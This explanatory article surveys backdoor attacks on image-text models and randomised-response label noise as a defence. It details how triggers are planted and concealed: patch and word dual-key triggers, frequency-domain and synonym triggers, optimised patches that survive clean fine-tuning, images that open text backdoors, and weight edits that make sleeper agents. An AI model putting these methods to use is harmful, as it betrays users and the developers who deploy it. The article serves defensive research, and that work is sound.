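# Randomised-response defences against backdoors in multimodal learning models

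## What is a backdoor in a model that reads images and text?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. A multimodal model takes more than one kind of input, here images and text, so the trigger can be in the image, the text, or both.

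Some defences against backdoors work by adding randomness. Randomised response, the simplest of them, keeps each value with a fixed probability and otherwise swaps it for a random alternative. Researchers have tried this rule on image classifiers, and looser kinds of random change on multimodal models. Whether either can help depends on what there is to randomise and who has access to it. For example, a defender might have access to the answers in a training set, or only to the photograph that a user has just uploaded.

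### One patch, one wrong answer

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a picture and a question and returns an answer. Given a photograph of a kitchen and the question "What colour is the kettle?", a working model answers "red". A backdoored model also answers "red", but if somebody pastes a small square patch into the photograph, it gives the target output, which is a response the attacker chose in advance.

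Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built backdoors of this sort to test a repair method in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. They took LLaVA-1.5-7B, an openly available model, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller dataset) on 3,000 examples, each with an image, a question and an answer. In some examples they added a patch to the image and replaced the answer with "you have been hacked lol". The resulting model produced that phrase on 92.29% of patched test inputs and scored 76.92 out of 100 on ordinary ones. When they used Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, it produced the phrase on every patched input and scored 84.24 on ordinary ones. A copy of Qwen3-VL fine-tuned without poisoned examples also scored 84.24, so a buyer who checked only ordinary performance could not have detected the backdoor.

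In symbols, let $x$ be an image, $q$ a question and $o$ the right answer. Write $x \oplus \Theta$ for the image with the trigger added and $o^*$ for the target output. The attacker wants a model $f$ for which

$$f(x, q) = o \quad\text{and}\quad f(x \oplus \Theta, q) = o^*.$$

The second equation should hold for any image that carries the trigger. In targeted poisoning, by contrast, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model errs on one particular input, and no trigger is needed. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes data poisoning, which causes bad behaviour on benign inputs, from a backdoor, which causes it only when the trigger is present.

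*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that runs twelve attacks against two open models, sorts attackers' aims into five groups. When triggered, the model may refuse to answer, add an advertisement to an otherwise correct answer, ignore its safety rules, call one thing by another's name, or describe a completely different picture.

### Measuring a backdoor

Three numbers recur in nearly every experiment, and a small invented case shows how they work. An attacker alters 50 of the 1,000 examples in a training set. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, is 5%. (Some researchers divide by the clean examples instead, as in *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025). That gives 50/950, or about 5.3%.)

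We now test the trained model on 50 new pairs of image and question. Without the patch it gets 38 right, so its clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs that carry no trigger, is 76%. We then paste the patch into all 50 images. The target output is "wallet", which is the correct answer for two of the pairs, so we leave those two out. The model answers "wallet" for 42 of the other 48, so the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the target output, is 87.5%. Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) follow the same rule in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, counting a test input only if the target matches none of the ten answers that human annotators gave.

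A success rate also needs a baseline. In the safety-rule tests of *BackdoorVLM*, LLaVA-1.5 misbehaved on 35.6% of requests without a trigger before any fine-tuning. A model that the researchers then poisoned with a small image patch misbehaved on 32.3% of triggered requests and 26.1% of untriggered ones, a difference of only 6.2 percentage points.

The effect of the poisoning rate depends on the trigger. In the same benchmark, at a rate of about 1%, the small patch made LLaVA-1.5 refuse to answer 0% of the time, compared with 97.3% for a faint pattern blended over the whole image and 100% for triggers in the text. At 5%, the patch succeeded 99.3% of the time. None of these runs included a randomising defence, but they suggest that spoiling a fraction of the poisoned examples could weaken a patch when the poisoning rate is barely high enough for it to work, and do little against a trigger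 word.

Clean accuracy is hard to measure when a model writes captions, because an image has no single right caption. Researchers then use scores such as CIDEr, which compares the model's wording with captions that people wrote. In *BackdoorVLM*, Qwen2.5-VL had a CIDEr score of 37.6 before fine-tuning and about 138 after fine-tuning on partly poisoned data. *BackdoorVLM* explains that such scores vary greatly with the format and style of the responses; the poison did not make the model better at captioning. A defended model should therefore be compared with one that went through the same fine-tuning without the defence.

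Comparing numbers between studies is even riskier. *Meta-Research on Backdoors* (2026), a review of 16 papers on multimodal attacks and defences, found that 14 used custom, non-overlapping datasets, and that "attack success" sometimes meant a shift in image search results and sometimes compliance in generated text.

### Three kinds of model, three kinds of label

In an image classifier, the label is the class that the training set assigns to an image. Multimodal models have no uniform equivalent, so a defender who wants to randomise labels must first work out what serves as the label.

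**Contrastive models** learn to place matching images and captions close together. CLIP, the best-known example, has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and another that does the same for a caption. Training takes a batch of $N$ pairs with image embeddings $u_i$ and caption embeddings $v_i$, and minimises

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\langle u_i, v_i\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\langle u_i, v_j\rangle/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{\langle u_i, v_i\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\langle u_j, v_i\rangle/\tau}}\right],$$

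where $\langle u, v\rangle$ measures similarity and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from far ones. The first term rewards an image for being closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second does the same from the caption's side. To classify a new image, a user writes descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and takes the closest.

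In these models, the caption serves as the label. An attacker who wants the model to treat images with the patch as basketballs pairs them with captions about basketball and adds them to the training data. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, pointed out that, unlike in a classifier, training can fit a false pair in two ways. It can move the image's embedding towards the caption's, which is what the attacker wants, or move the caption's embedding towards the image's, which is useless to the attacker. They therefore used many different captions, since shifting one kind of image is easier than shifting all of those captions. With 0.01% of the data poisoned, or 300 images out of 3 million, the attack succeeded about half the time. The model had learned to recognise the patch itself, and pairs of images that carried it had an average similarity of 0.78,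 against roughly 0.1 for ordinary pairs.

For a defender, then, the natural thing to randomise is the pairing: which caption goes with which image.

**Fusion models** combine features of the image with features of the question and pick an answer from a finite list. *Learning Answer Embeddings for Visual Question Answering* (2018) describes the usual shortcut of treating the most frequent correct answers in the training set as the only possible answers. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017) could use extra training questions only if their correct answers were already in the model's answer vocabulary. The label is an entry in the answer list, which makes this the multimodal case closest to an ordinary classifier. Randomised response carries over directly, because a defender knows every answer that could replace a label such as "red".

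The models that Walmer and colleagues attacked belong to this group. Each used a fixed object detector to turn the image into features, and the detector could distort a patch or miss it. Plain coloured patches succeeded only about 59% of the time on average, with wide variation between models. Patches optimised to strongly activate the detector succeeded 89% of the time, and a single trigger word in the question succeeded 100% of the time.

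**Generative vision-language models** write their answers. LLaVA and Qwen3-VL are of this kind: an image encoder extracts features, a small adapter translates them into a form that a language model can take in, and the language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For an answer $o = (o_1, \dots, o_T)$, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(o_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, x, q).$$

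*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced LLaVA, includes only the answer's tokens in this sum and treats the image and the question as conditions. In LLaVA's first stage of training, the answer is the image's original caption. The label is therefore the whole written answer, so strict randomised response no longer has an obvious list of labels to draw from. A defender could swap in an answer from another example, but this may produce a fluent reply to the wrong question. Replacing single tokens at random is also possible, since the token vocabulary is finite, but the result may not be a sentence. Some attacks complicate this further. For example, TrojVLM, one of the six attacks that Yang and colleagues tested, inserts the target phrase into an otherwise normal answer, so most of the poisoned label is correct.

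### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker can only add examples to the training data. Developers collect millions or billions of image-caption pairs from the open web, so the attacker needs no access to anyone's systems. In *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who knows the model's architecture and training procedure but cannot change how training runs. Such an attacker therefore cannot change the defender's loss function or remove any noise the defender adds.

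An attacker who runs the fine-tuning has more control. Many organisations send this work to outside services, which can choose the data, the loss and the number of steps. A malicious service can, for instance, give the poisoned examples extra weight. Yang and colleagues assume such an attacker but let it change only the adapter, reasoning that anyone could compare the other parts with the public originals. Walmer and colleagues likewise assume a customer who gets a finished VQA model from a malicious supplier.

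Finally, an attacker can edit the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and release the result. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for testing defences, lists this kind of model modification separately from data poisoning and control of training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent, and that frontier AI agents can spot the anomalous edits. This attack needs no poisoned training examples, so a defender has no labels to randomise.

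Companies treat these routes as practical security problems. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) described how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can trigger remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The paper is about coding agents, but teams that build image-text models also download data and weights from strangers. Earlier that year, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* presented a scanner for language models with openly released weights. Its developers had not yet tried it on multimodal models.

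### Where the defender can act

A defender who trains the model can filter the data, perturb it, or change the training procedure. Randomising labels makes sense only when the defender controls training, and it protects mainly against attackers who contribute data. Asking a fine-tuning service to add noise to the labels doesn't help if the service is the attacker.

A customer who receives a suspect model can still repair it. *BadCLIP++* (2026) classes such repairs as model-based defences, separate from defences used during training or at inference, when the finished model handles users' inputs. Further training on clean examples is unreliable. When Yang and colleagues tried it on the patch backdoor in LLaVA-1.5, the attack success rate rose from 92.29% to 99.22%; on Qwen3-VL it fell from 100% to 7.23%, but the clean score dropped from 84.24 to 58.01. Their own method, which does not randomise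 labels or inputs, briefly trains a reference copy on 64 clean examples, finds the directions in which the suspect model's weights moved but the reference's did not, and subtracts them. It reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all the main tests, which covered two models, two tasks and six attacks. This sets a high standard for randomised defences, at least when the customer has both the suspect and original weights.

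At inference, the defender can change the input before the model processes it. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) calls this input-side sanitisation. A customer can do it without access to the weights or knowledge of how the backdoor got in. However, the backdoor stays in the model, and each query requires extra computation. Random changes must also destroy enough of the trigger to stop it from working. In text-only language models, Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger phrase often still activate the backdoor, and in some models a single token from the phrase can do so. If damaged image patches also work as triggers, blurring or masking one corner of a patch will not be enough.

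## How can a trigger be hidden across image and text?

An attacker can split a trigger between image and text, creating a dual-key trigger that activates the backdoor only when both halves are present. Such a backdoor is harder to find because each half does nothing on its own. In principle, destroying either half is enough to prevent activation.

### A patch and a word

Walmer and colleagues built the first dual-key backdoors, in models for visual question answering. They placed a small square patch in the middle of the picture and the word "consider" at the start of the question. When both were there, the model answered "wallet", whatever the question. Write $q \oplus w$ for the question with the trigger word added. The attacker then wants a model for which

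$$f(x \oplus \Theta,\, q \oplus w) = o^*, \qquad f(x \oplus \Theta,\, q) = o, \qquad f(x,\, q \oplus w) = o.$$

The main advantage for the attacker is that the backdoor rarely activates by accident. Suppose one ordinary picture in 1,000 contains something close enough to the patch, and one ordinary question in 1,000 contains the word. A single-trigger backdoor would activate about once in 1,000 uses, while a dual-key backdoor would activate about once in a million if the two coincidences are independent.

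Training does not automatically produce a model that satisfies the second and third equations. When Walmer and colleagues trained only on examples that contained both halves, the models generally learned to respond to one of them, usually the word. Because the patch and the word always appear together in such data, the rule "answer 'wallet' if the question starts with 'consider'" fits every poisoned example, and it is easier to learn than the rule the attacker intended.

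They therefore divided the poisoned examples into three equal groups. The first had the patch, the word and the answer "wallet". The second had only the patch and the third only the word, and both kept their correct answers. A model that relied on the word alone would now get the third group wrong, so training pushes it towards needing the patch as well.

This affects any defender who hopes to randomise labels. At a poisoning rate of 1%, only about one training example in 300 has a wrong answer. The other altered examples have correct answers but contain either a patch in the picture or an odd first word in the question, so a filter for wrong answers will not remove them.

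The choice of patch affects how well the model learns to require both the patch and the word. The best patch optimised for the object detector gave an attack success rate of 98.3% with both present and 1.1% with the word alone. Plain coloured patches reached 80.1% at best, and in models trained with them, the word alone set off the backdoor on almost 30% of questions on average. The patch alone almost never did (under 0.3%).

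A lower poisoning rate made the imbalance worse. At 0.1%, the backdoor with the best plain patch succeeded 66.7% of the time when the patch and the word were both present, and 45.1% of the time with the word alone. It was meant to require both, but was largely a text backdoor. With the optimised patch, the figures were 91.1% and 1.3%. Clean accuracy hardly changed in any of these runs, falling by only about 0.2% even with 10% of the data poisoned.

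Walmer and colleagues then trained 240 backdoored models, covering ten architectures and four object detectors. On average, the attack succeeded 77.2% of the time with plain patches and 91.8% with optimised ones. Larger models tended to be better at learning to respond only when the patch and the word appeared together. With the same detector and optimised patches, the word alone triggered the backdoor 12.2% of the time in the smallest model and 7.2% in the largest.

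### Searching both inputs at once

A customer who receives a finished model can look for a backdoor by trying to reconstruct its trigger, a method called trigger inversion. The customer takes a few clean examples and a candidate target output, say "wallet", and searches for a single change that makes the model answer "wallet" on all of them, then repeats the search for every other answer in the model's list. No simple change should work this well unless the model has a backdoor, in which case the attacker's trigger does.

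A search that covers only one input will miss a dual-key trigger. If it varies only the images, even the attacker's exact patch will look harmless, because the model learned from half-triggered training examples to answer correctly when the patch appears with a clean question. A search that varies only the questions fails for the same reason.

In *TIJO*, Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023) searched for the image and text parts of the trigger together. When the object detector missed a candidate patch, the search had no information about how to improve it. They therefore searched for a pattern in the detector's output instead of in the pixels, and added it to all 36 image regions that the detector passes on. They suspected a model of having a backdoor more strongly when the best trigger they could find for it was more effective.

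They measured detection with AUC, the area under the ROC curve. A defender who flags every model with a suspicion score above some threshold will catch a share of the backdoored models and wrongly flag a share of the clean ones. The ROC curve plots the first share against the second as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For example, if two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the backdoored model scores higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUC is 0.75.

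On the dual-key models in TrojVQA, the collection that Walmer and colleagues released, the joint search had an AUC of 0.92. The often-quoted baseline of 0.6 comes from a method that inspects the weights in the model's last layer and does not search for a trigger. Most of the one-input searches scored below 0.6. The text-only version of TIJO scored 0.46 and three earlier methods scored between 0.48 and 0.50, though the image-only version of TIJO scored 0.67. Both TIJO versions did much better when the trigger was not split between image and text. The text-only search scored 0.98 on models with a trigger only in the text, and the image-only search scored at least 0.99 on models with a trigger only in the image.

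The joint search was less reliable against optimised patches, the more effective attack, scoring 0.86 compared with 0.97 for plain patches. Some clean models also had changes that worked almost as well as a planted trigger, which would cause false alarms. TIJO relies on a finite list of answers, which a generative model does not have. It does not use randomised response, and it detects backdoors but does not remove them.

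### A trigger in one input, the damage in the other

In image-text retrieval, a user submits a picture to find matching text, or text to find matching pictures. *BadCM* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) puts a trigger in the query so that the system returns items in the other medium from a category the attacker has chosen. For example, adding the trigger to a photograph of a giraffe might make the system return captions about cars.

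One attack hides its image trigger in the objects that the caption describes. It finds them by covering each object in turn and measuring how much worse the picture then matches its caption. A model that matches pictures with text has to use those objects, so a trigger placed there is likely to survive processing. In text, the attack swaps keywords for related words. "Two giraffes and another animal in a field" becomes "Two giraffes and another bull in a courtyard", which contains no strange word for a filter to remove. ONION, a defence that deletes words that don't fit their sentence, reduced a rare-word trigger's score from 77.7 to 11.2, but the keyword trigger's score only from 65.2 to 36.1.

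With 5% of the training data poisoned, *BadCM* reports "attack success rates" of 87.4, 71.6 and 67.6 for the image trigger on three datasets, and 65.0 and 61.3 for the text trigger on two. These scores measure how highly items from the target category rank in the results, not the percentage of triggered queries that worked. For each returned item that belongs to the target category, one computes the share of results up to and including that position that belong to it, and then averages these shares. If the first and third of three results belong, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average is 0.83. Ordinary queries will also return some items from the category, and the comparison table leaves this score blank for the unpoisoned model, so it is hard to say how much the trigger added.

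The same researchers adapted their method to dual-key attacks on visual question answering, using Walmer and colleagues' settings, and this time measured the share of triggered inputs that produced the target output. That share ranged from 77% to 85%, depending on the model and the target output. The visible, optimised patches succeeded over 98% of the time on the same models, so hiding the trigger lowered the success rate by about 14 to 21 percentage points.

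One of the defences tested is closer to random perturbation, though much looser than randomised response. It transforms the training images, treats those whose features change most as poisoned, then trains the model to forget them. This cut the score of an ordinary patch to 9.8, but the hidden trigger still scored 72.3 because its features changed less than expected under the transformations.

Another attack of this kind targets contrastive models. In *BadCLIP* (the predecessor of BadCLIP++), Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the public CLIP model on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of which (0.3%) combined a patched image with a caption about bananas. The resulting model classified 98.81% of patched images as bananas, and its clean accuracy was 58.60%, compared with 59.69% for the original. The attack poisons both images and captions during training, but the trigger is only in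 the image. When the model is used, the user supplies the text as class descriptions, which the attacker can't change.

This attack differs from others in its patch, which Liang and colleagues optimised so that the original CLIP already placed patched images close to banana captions and to photographs of real bananas. The poisoned training then had to change the weights very little, which makes the backdoor harder to detect. The backdoor is also harder to remove, because further training on real bananas doesn't contradict it. The researchers tested removal with CleanCLIP, a defence that fine-tunes the model on clean pairs and altered copies of them. After CleanCLIP, their patch still worked 89.60% of the time, compared with 17.13% for an ordinary patch. The rate was 74.47% when they matched the patch only to captions and 65.24% when they matched it only to photographs.

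Liang and colleagues describe an ideal case in which an image patch misleads the original model with no change to its weights. A defender would then have no false captions to randomise. The actual attack did use false captions, but the closer a patch gets to that ideal, the less randomising captions should help.

### Triggers that pass for ordinary input

An attacker can also choose a trigger that users supply themselves. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop's product search that returns one particular item whenever a query contains "T-shirt". Customers set off the backdoor, so the attacker does nothing after deployment. This attack depends on the accidental activation that Walmer and colleagues designed their trigger to avoid. It is also more likely to be discovered,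 since any tester who happens to type the word may notice. An attacker may therefore prefer a moderate success rate to a perfect one.

In the simplest version, the attacker changes the target of every training example that contains the trigger word, so the poisoning rate equals the word's frequency (2% if 2% of the queries mention T-shirts). In other versions, the attacker changes only some of those examples, or leaves them alone and adds new ones, so the remaining clean examples contradict the poisoned ones. If 600 of the 1,000 examples containing the word point to the attacker's product, a model that relied on the word alone would be right only 60% of the time. In tests on image retrieval and visual question answering, the attack success rate depended strongly on how many clean examples contained the word and on the quality of any examples the attacker added.

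The researchers could also adjust the backdoor's strength without editing the poisoned data again, by making small calculated changes to the poisoned images during training. Changes that made an image less useful for predicting the target led the model to rely more on the word, and changes that made it more useful had the opposite effect. These changes were not random, but they point to a risk for a defender who adds noise only to training images. A model that can learn less from the images may depend more on the text, including any trigger word in it.

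Image triggers can be inconspicuous too. *FreqDoor* (2026) presents an attack on three generative models, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, that leaves the question untouched and hides the trigger in the frequency domain of the image. Any image can be written as a sum of waves of light and dark. For a grey image of $N \times N$ pixels,

$$x(a,b) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u=0}^{N-1}\sum_{v=0}^{N-1} F(u,v)\, e^{2\pi i (ua+vb)/N},$$

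where $F(u,v)$ sets the strength and position of one wave. Slow waves carry the broad shapes and fast ones carry fine detail. Changing a few values of $F$ slightly alters pixels all over the image, so there is no patch to find, cover or cut out.

Such faint triggers can be about as effective as visible ones. *BadCM* reports results for FTrojan, an earlier frequency trigger, at a poisoning rate of 5%. On one dataset of photographs, FTrojan had a ranking score of 86.8 and a visible patch scored 87.1. The average squared change to a pixel was about 1.8 for FTrojan and 195 for the patch. Another frequency trigger, FIBA, scored only 71.4 on the same data.

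### When two triggers collapse into one

A model trained with triggers in both image and text may learn a backdoor that relies mostly on one of them. In *When One Modality Rules Them All*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. They paired an image trigger, such as a white box, with a text trigger, such as the made-up word "mignneko", and trained the model to produce a fixed target picture. The resulting backdoor relied almost entirely on the text trigger, an outcome they call backdoor modality collapse.

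To measure this, they gave each output a score $v$ for how much closer it was to the target picture than to the normal result. They computed $v$ with no trigger ($\emptyset$), with the image trigger ($I$), with the text trigger ($T$) and with both ($IT$). The text trigger's credit, known in game theory as its Shapley value, is the average gain from adding it, with and without the image trigger already there:

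$$\phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(T) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(IT) - v(I)\big].$$

The image trigger's credit $\phi_I$ has the same form with the roles swapped. A third number measures whether the two together do more than the sum of their separate effects:

$$\mathcal{I} = v(IT) - v(I) - v(T) + v(\emptyset).$$

Three idealised cases illustrate these numbers. Let $v$ be 1 when the backdoor activates and 0 otherwise. If the backdoor needs both triggers, each gets a credit of ½ and $\mathcal{I} = 1$. If either trigger alone is enough, each still gets ½, but $\mathcal{I} = -1$. If only the text matters, the text gets 1, the image gets 0 and $\mathcal{I} = 0$.

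Wang, Dai and colleagues first poisoned 5% of the data with examples that contained both triggers. With the white box as the image trigger and "mignneko" as the text trigger, the text's credit was 0.953, the image's was 0.0045 and $\mathcal{I}$ was −0.009. These values are very close to the text-only case. Across 18 combinations of trigger pair, training method and poisoning rate, the text's credit ranged from 0.74 to 1.00, the image's was at most 0.14, and $\mathcal{I}$ was always negative.

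They also tried to build a backdoor that either trigger could activate, using three equal groups of poisoned examples: text trigger only, image trigger only, and both. The text still dominated, and the white box had a credit of just 0.006 when each group made up 5% of the data. Image triggers can work on their own, since models that learned them without a competing text trigger responded to them 61% to 78% of the time, compared with 99.6% for text triggers. The researchers suggest that text provides a stronger and more consistent training signal, so the model learns to rely on it and neglects the image. This is a good explanation for the data in which the triggers always appeared together, but it is less convincing here, because relying on text gives the wrong output on every example with only an image trigger.

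These results come from one model and one collection of face photographs. The data with both triggers also lacked correctly labelled examples containing only one trigger. Walmer and colleagues nearly eliminated the same imbalance by using such examples and a better patch, so an attacker can avoid collapse onto one trigger. But a success rate measured only with both triggers present can't show whether collapse has happened. *BackdoorVLM* avoids this problem by reporting separate rates for the text trigger, the image trigger and both together. Without separate rates, a defence that only removes a word might seem to defeat a two-input trigger.

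### Opening a text backdoor with a picture

A backdoor planted through one type of input can also be triggered through another. In models such as LLaVA, the language model processes image features and words in one sequence, as vectors of the same kind. If a backdoor responds to the vector for a trigger word, an image that produces a similar vector might activate it too.

In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in 13 open models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families, using text alone and leaving the vision part of each model unchanged. They fine-tuned the models on clean prompts and poisoned versions of the same prompts, which implies a poisoning rate of around 50%, far higher than in the other attacks. They then altered an image's representation to resemble that of the trigger word, and paired the image with clean text.

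Their main measure is relative. If $A$ stands for the attack success rate, then whenever the altered image raises it,

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{image}} - A_{\text{clean}}}{A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Suppose the bad output appears 5% of the time without a trigger, 85% with the text trigger and 45% with the altered image. Then $R$ is 0.5. Most of the measured scores were above 0, and several were above 1, meaning the image worked better than the text trigger. But an image can score high even if its success rate is low. If the text trigger raised success only from 10% to 20%, an image that did the same would score 1.

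The attacker needs the model's weights, must know the text trigger, and cannot always find an image that works. In a test on eight poisoned models, with 100 photographs for each, the search found working images for five of the models. It succeeded on all 100 photographs for one of them and on only 4 for two others. Still, a defender who filters or perturbs only the text could leave the model open to attack through the image. *Under the Skin* suggests that models with cross-attention, which keeps image and text information more separate, may resist the attack, but the supporting results are preliminary.

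### Three logical forms

The attacker's training data therefore does not determine which inputs can activate the backdoor. Collapse can turn a backdoor meant to need both triggers into one that needs only the text trigger, and a specially made image can activate a text backdoor without the trigger word. A defender has to test the finished model with each trigger separately and with both together. A random change has to destroy only one trigger if the backdoor needs both, but it has to destroy both if either can activate the backdoor.

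| Logical form | When the target output appears | Example | What a search of one input finds | Ideal credits and interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input | When the chosen input carries its trigger | The image patch of Liang and colleagues: 0.3% poisoned, 98.81% success | The trigger, if the search covers the right input | 1 for that input, 0 for the other; $\mathcal{I} = 0$ |
| Both inputs | Only when image and text both carry their triggers | The patch and word of Walmer and colleagues: 1% poisoned, 98.3% success | Usually nothing | ½ each; $\mathcal{I} = 1$ |
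| Either input | When the image, the text or both carry a trigger | The separate-trigger training in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, though the text did most of the work | One trigger, while the other may remain | ½ each; $\mathcal{I} = -1$ |

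## What is randomised response, and why might it weaken a backdoor?

Randomised response began as a survey technique for sensitive questions. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of 1,000 people have cheated on their taxes. Each person tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A "yes" then doesn't prove that someone cheated, because a person who never has will still say it a quarter of the time.

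The researcher can still estimate how many people cheated. If 200 of 1,000 people have cheated, about 150 of them will say "yes", and so will about 200 of the other 800, for a total of 350, or 35%. The researcher subtracts the 25% of respondents who say "yes" because of the second toss, then doubles the remaining 10% to get 20%.

Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, used a spinner instead of a coin. It pointed to group A with probability $p$ and to group B otherwise, and the respondent reported only whether it pointed to their own group. If a share $\pi$ of the population belongs to group A, the expected share of "yes" answers is

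$$\pi p + (1-\pi)(1-p),$$

which the researcher can solve for $\pi$ unless $p = 1/2$, when the answers carry no information. Warner noted that a survey in which people name their own group, and tell the truth with probability $p$, has the same statistical properties. Machine-learning researchers use this second form. The noise has a price. With $p = 0.75$ and two equal groups, Warner needed about 400 respondents for the precision that 100 truthful ones would give.

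A defender can randomise training labels in the same way. Each label becomes unreliable on its own, which is useful if an attacker may have altered it. But Warner designed the method to preserve patterns across many answers, so a backdoor may also survive, because it is a pattern across many labels.

### The rule for many labels

A training set usually has more than two possible labels. For $K$ of them, Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, give the standard rule. If the true label is $y$, the defender reports a label $\tilde y$ with

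$$\Pr[\tilde y = \hat y] = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+K-1} & \text{if } \hat y = y,\\[2mm] \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+K-1} & \text{for each other label.}\end{cases}$$

The true label is $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely as any other single label. At $\varepsilon = 0$ all labels are equally likely, and a larger $\varepsilon$ means less noise. The coin-toss survey is the case $K = 2$ with $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1, because a respondent gives the true answer three times as often as the false one.

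For ten labels and $\varepsilon = 2$, $e^\varepsilon$ is about 7.39, so the defender keeps the true label with probability $7.39/16.39 = 0.451$ and picks each of the other nine with probability $0.061$. The table gives a few more cases. Its figures and those in the worked examples that follow are illustrative calculations, not experimental results.

| Possible labels | $\varepsilon$ | Chance of keeping the true label | Chance of each other label |
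|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 2 | 45.1% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 4 | 85.8% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 2 | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 7.8 | 45% | 0.02% |

Researchers count noise rates in different ways, so rates from different papers may not be directly comparable. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, count the share of labels that change, which is 55% for ten possible labels and $\varepsilon = 2$. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) counts the share of labels that a uniform draw replaces. This rate is 61% for the same noise, because the draw sometimes picks the true label again.

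### From noisy labels to differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one training example can change the distribution of a procedure's results. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let $A$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

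$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. Randomised response does not need it, so $\delta = 0$ from here on. Label differential privacy is the same condition for pairs of datasets that differ only in one example's label.

The proof that randomised response meets this condition is short. Suppose one example has the label $y$ in $D$ and $y'$ in $D'$. Whatever label the defender reports for it, the report is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely under $y$ as under $y'$, because the larger probability in the rule is exactly $e^\varepsilon$ times the smaller one. The other labels are the same in both datasets, and the defender randomises each one separately, so their probabilities cancel. Any complete list $\tilde{\mathbf y}$ of noisy labels is therefore at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely under $D$ as under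 $D'$. Training uses only this list and the shared inputs, so

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] = \sum_{\tilde{\mathbf y}} \Pr[\tilde{\mathbf y}\mid D]\,\Pr[\text{training on }\tilde{\mathbf y}\text{ gives a result in }S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D')\in S].$$

The argument works for any training method, so the defender can leave the model, the loss function and the optimiser alone.

The guarantee requires the defender to draw the noise only once. Ghazi and colleagues randomise each label before training and reuse the result in every pass over the data. If a defender drew new noise for each of ten passes at $\varepsilon = 2$, the attacker's label for an example would appear about 4.5 times and each alternative about 0.6 times. The model could then learn the attacker's label from that example alone, and the guarantee would weaken to $\varepsilon = 20$.

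### A limit on the attacker's chances

The same inequality limits what an attacker can achieve by altering labels. Let $P_k$ be the probability that the trained model gives the target output on some triggered input after the attacker has altered $k$ labels. Let $P_0$ be the probability when those $k$ labels are correct. One can get from the correct dataset to the altered one by changing one label at a time, and each change multiplies the probability by at most $e^\varepsilon$. After $k$ changes,

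$$P_k \le e^{k\varepsilon} P_0.$$

Privacy researchers call this property group privacy, because it extends the protection of one person's data to a group of $k$. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) used it to defend against poisoning. They assumed an attacker who knows the training data, the learning method and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise actually drawn. Their theorem is for full differential privacy, where the attacker may change inputs as well as labels, and may add or delete examples. The version for labels follows from the same steps.

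Suppose that $\varepsilon = 2$ and that a model trained on correct labels would give the target output 0.1% of the time. With three altered labels, the attacker's chance is at most $e^6 \times 0.1\%$, or about 40%. With four, the formula gives 298%, which rules out nothing. Applying the inequality to the chance that the attack fails gives a second limit,

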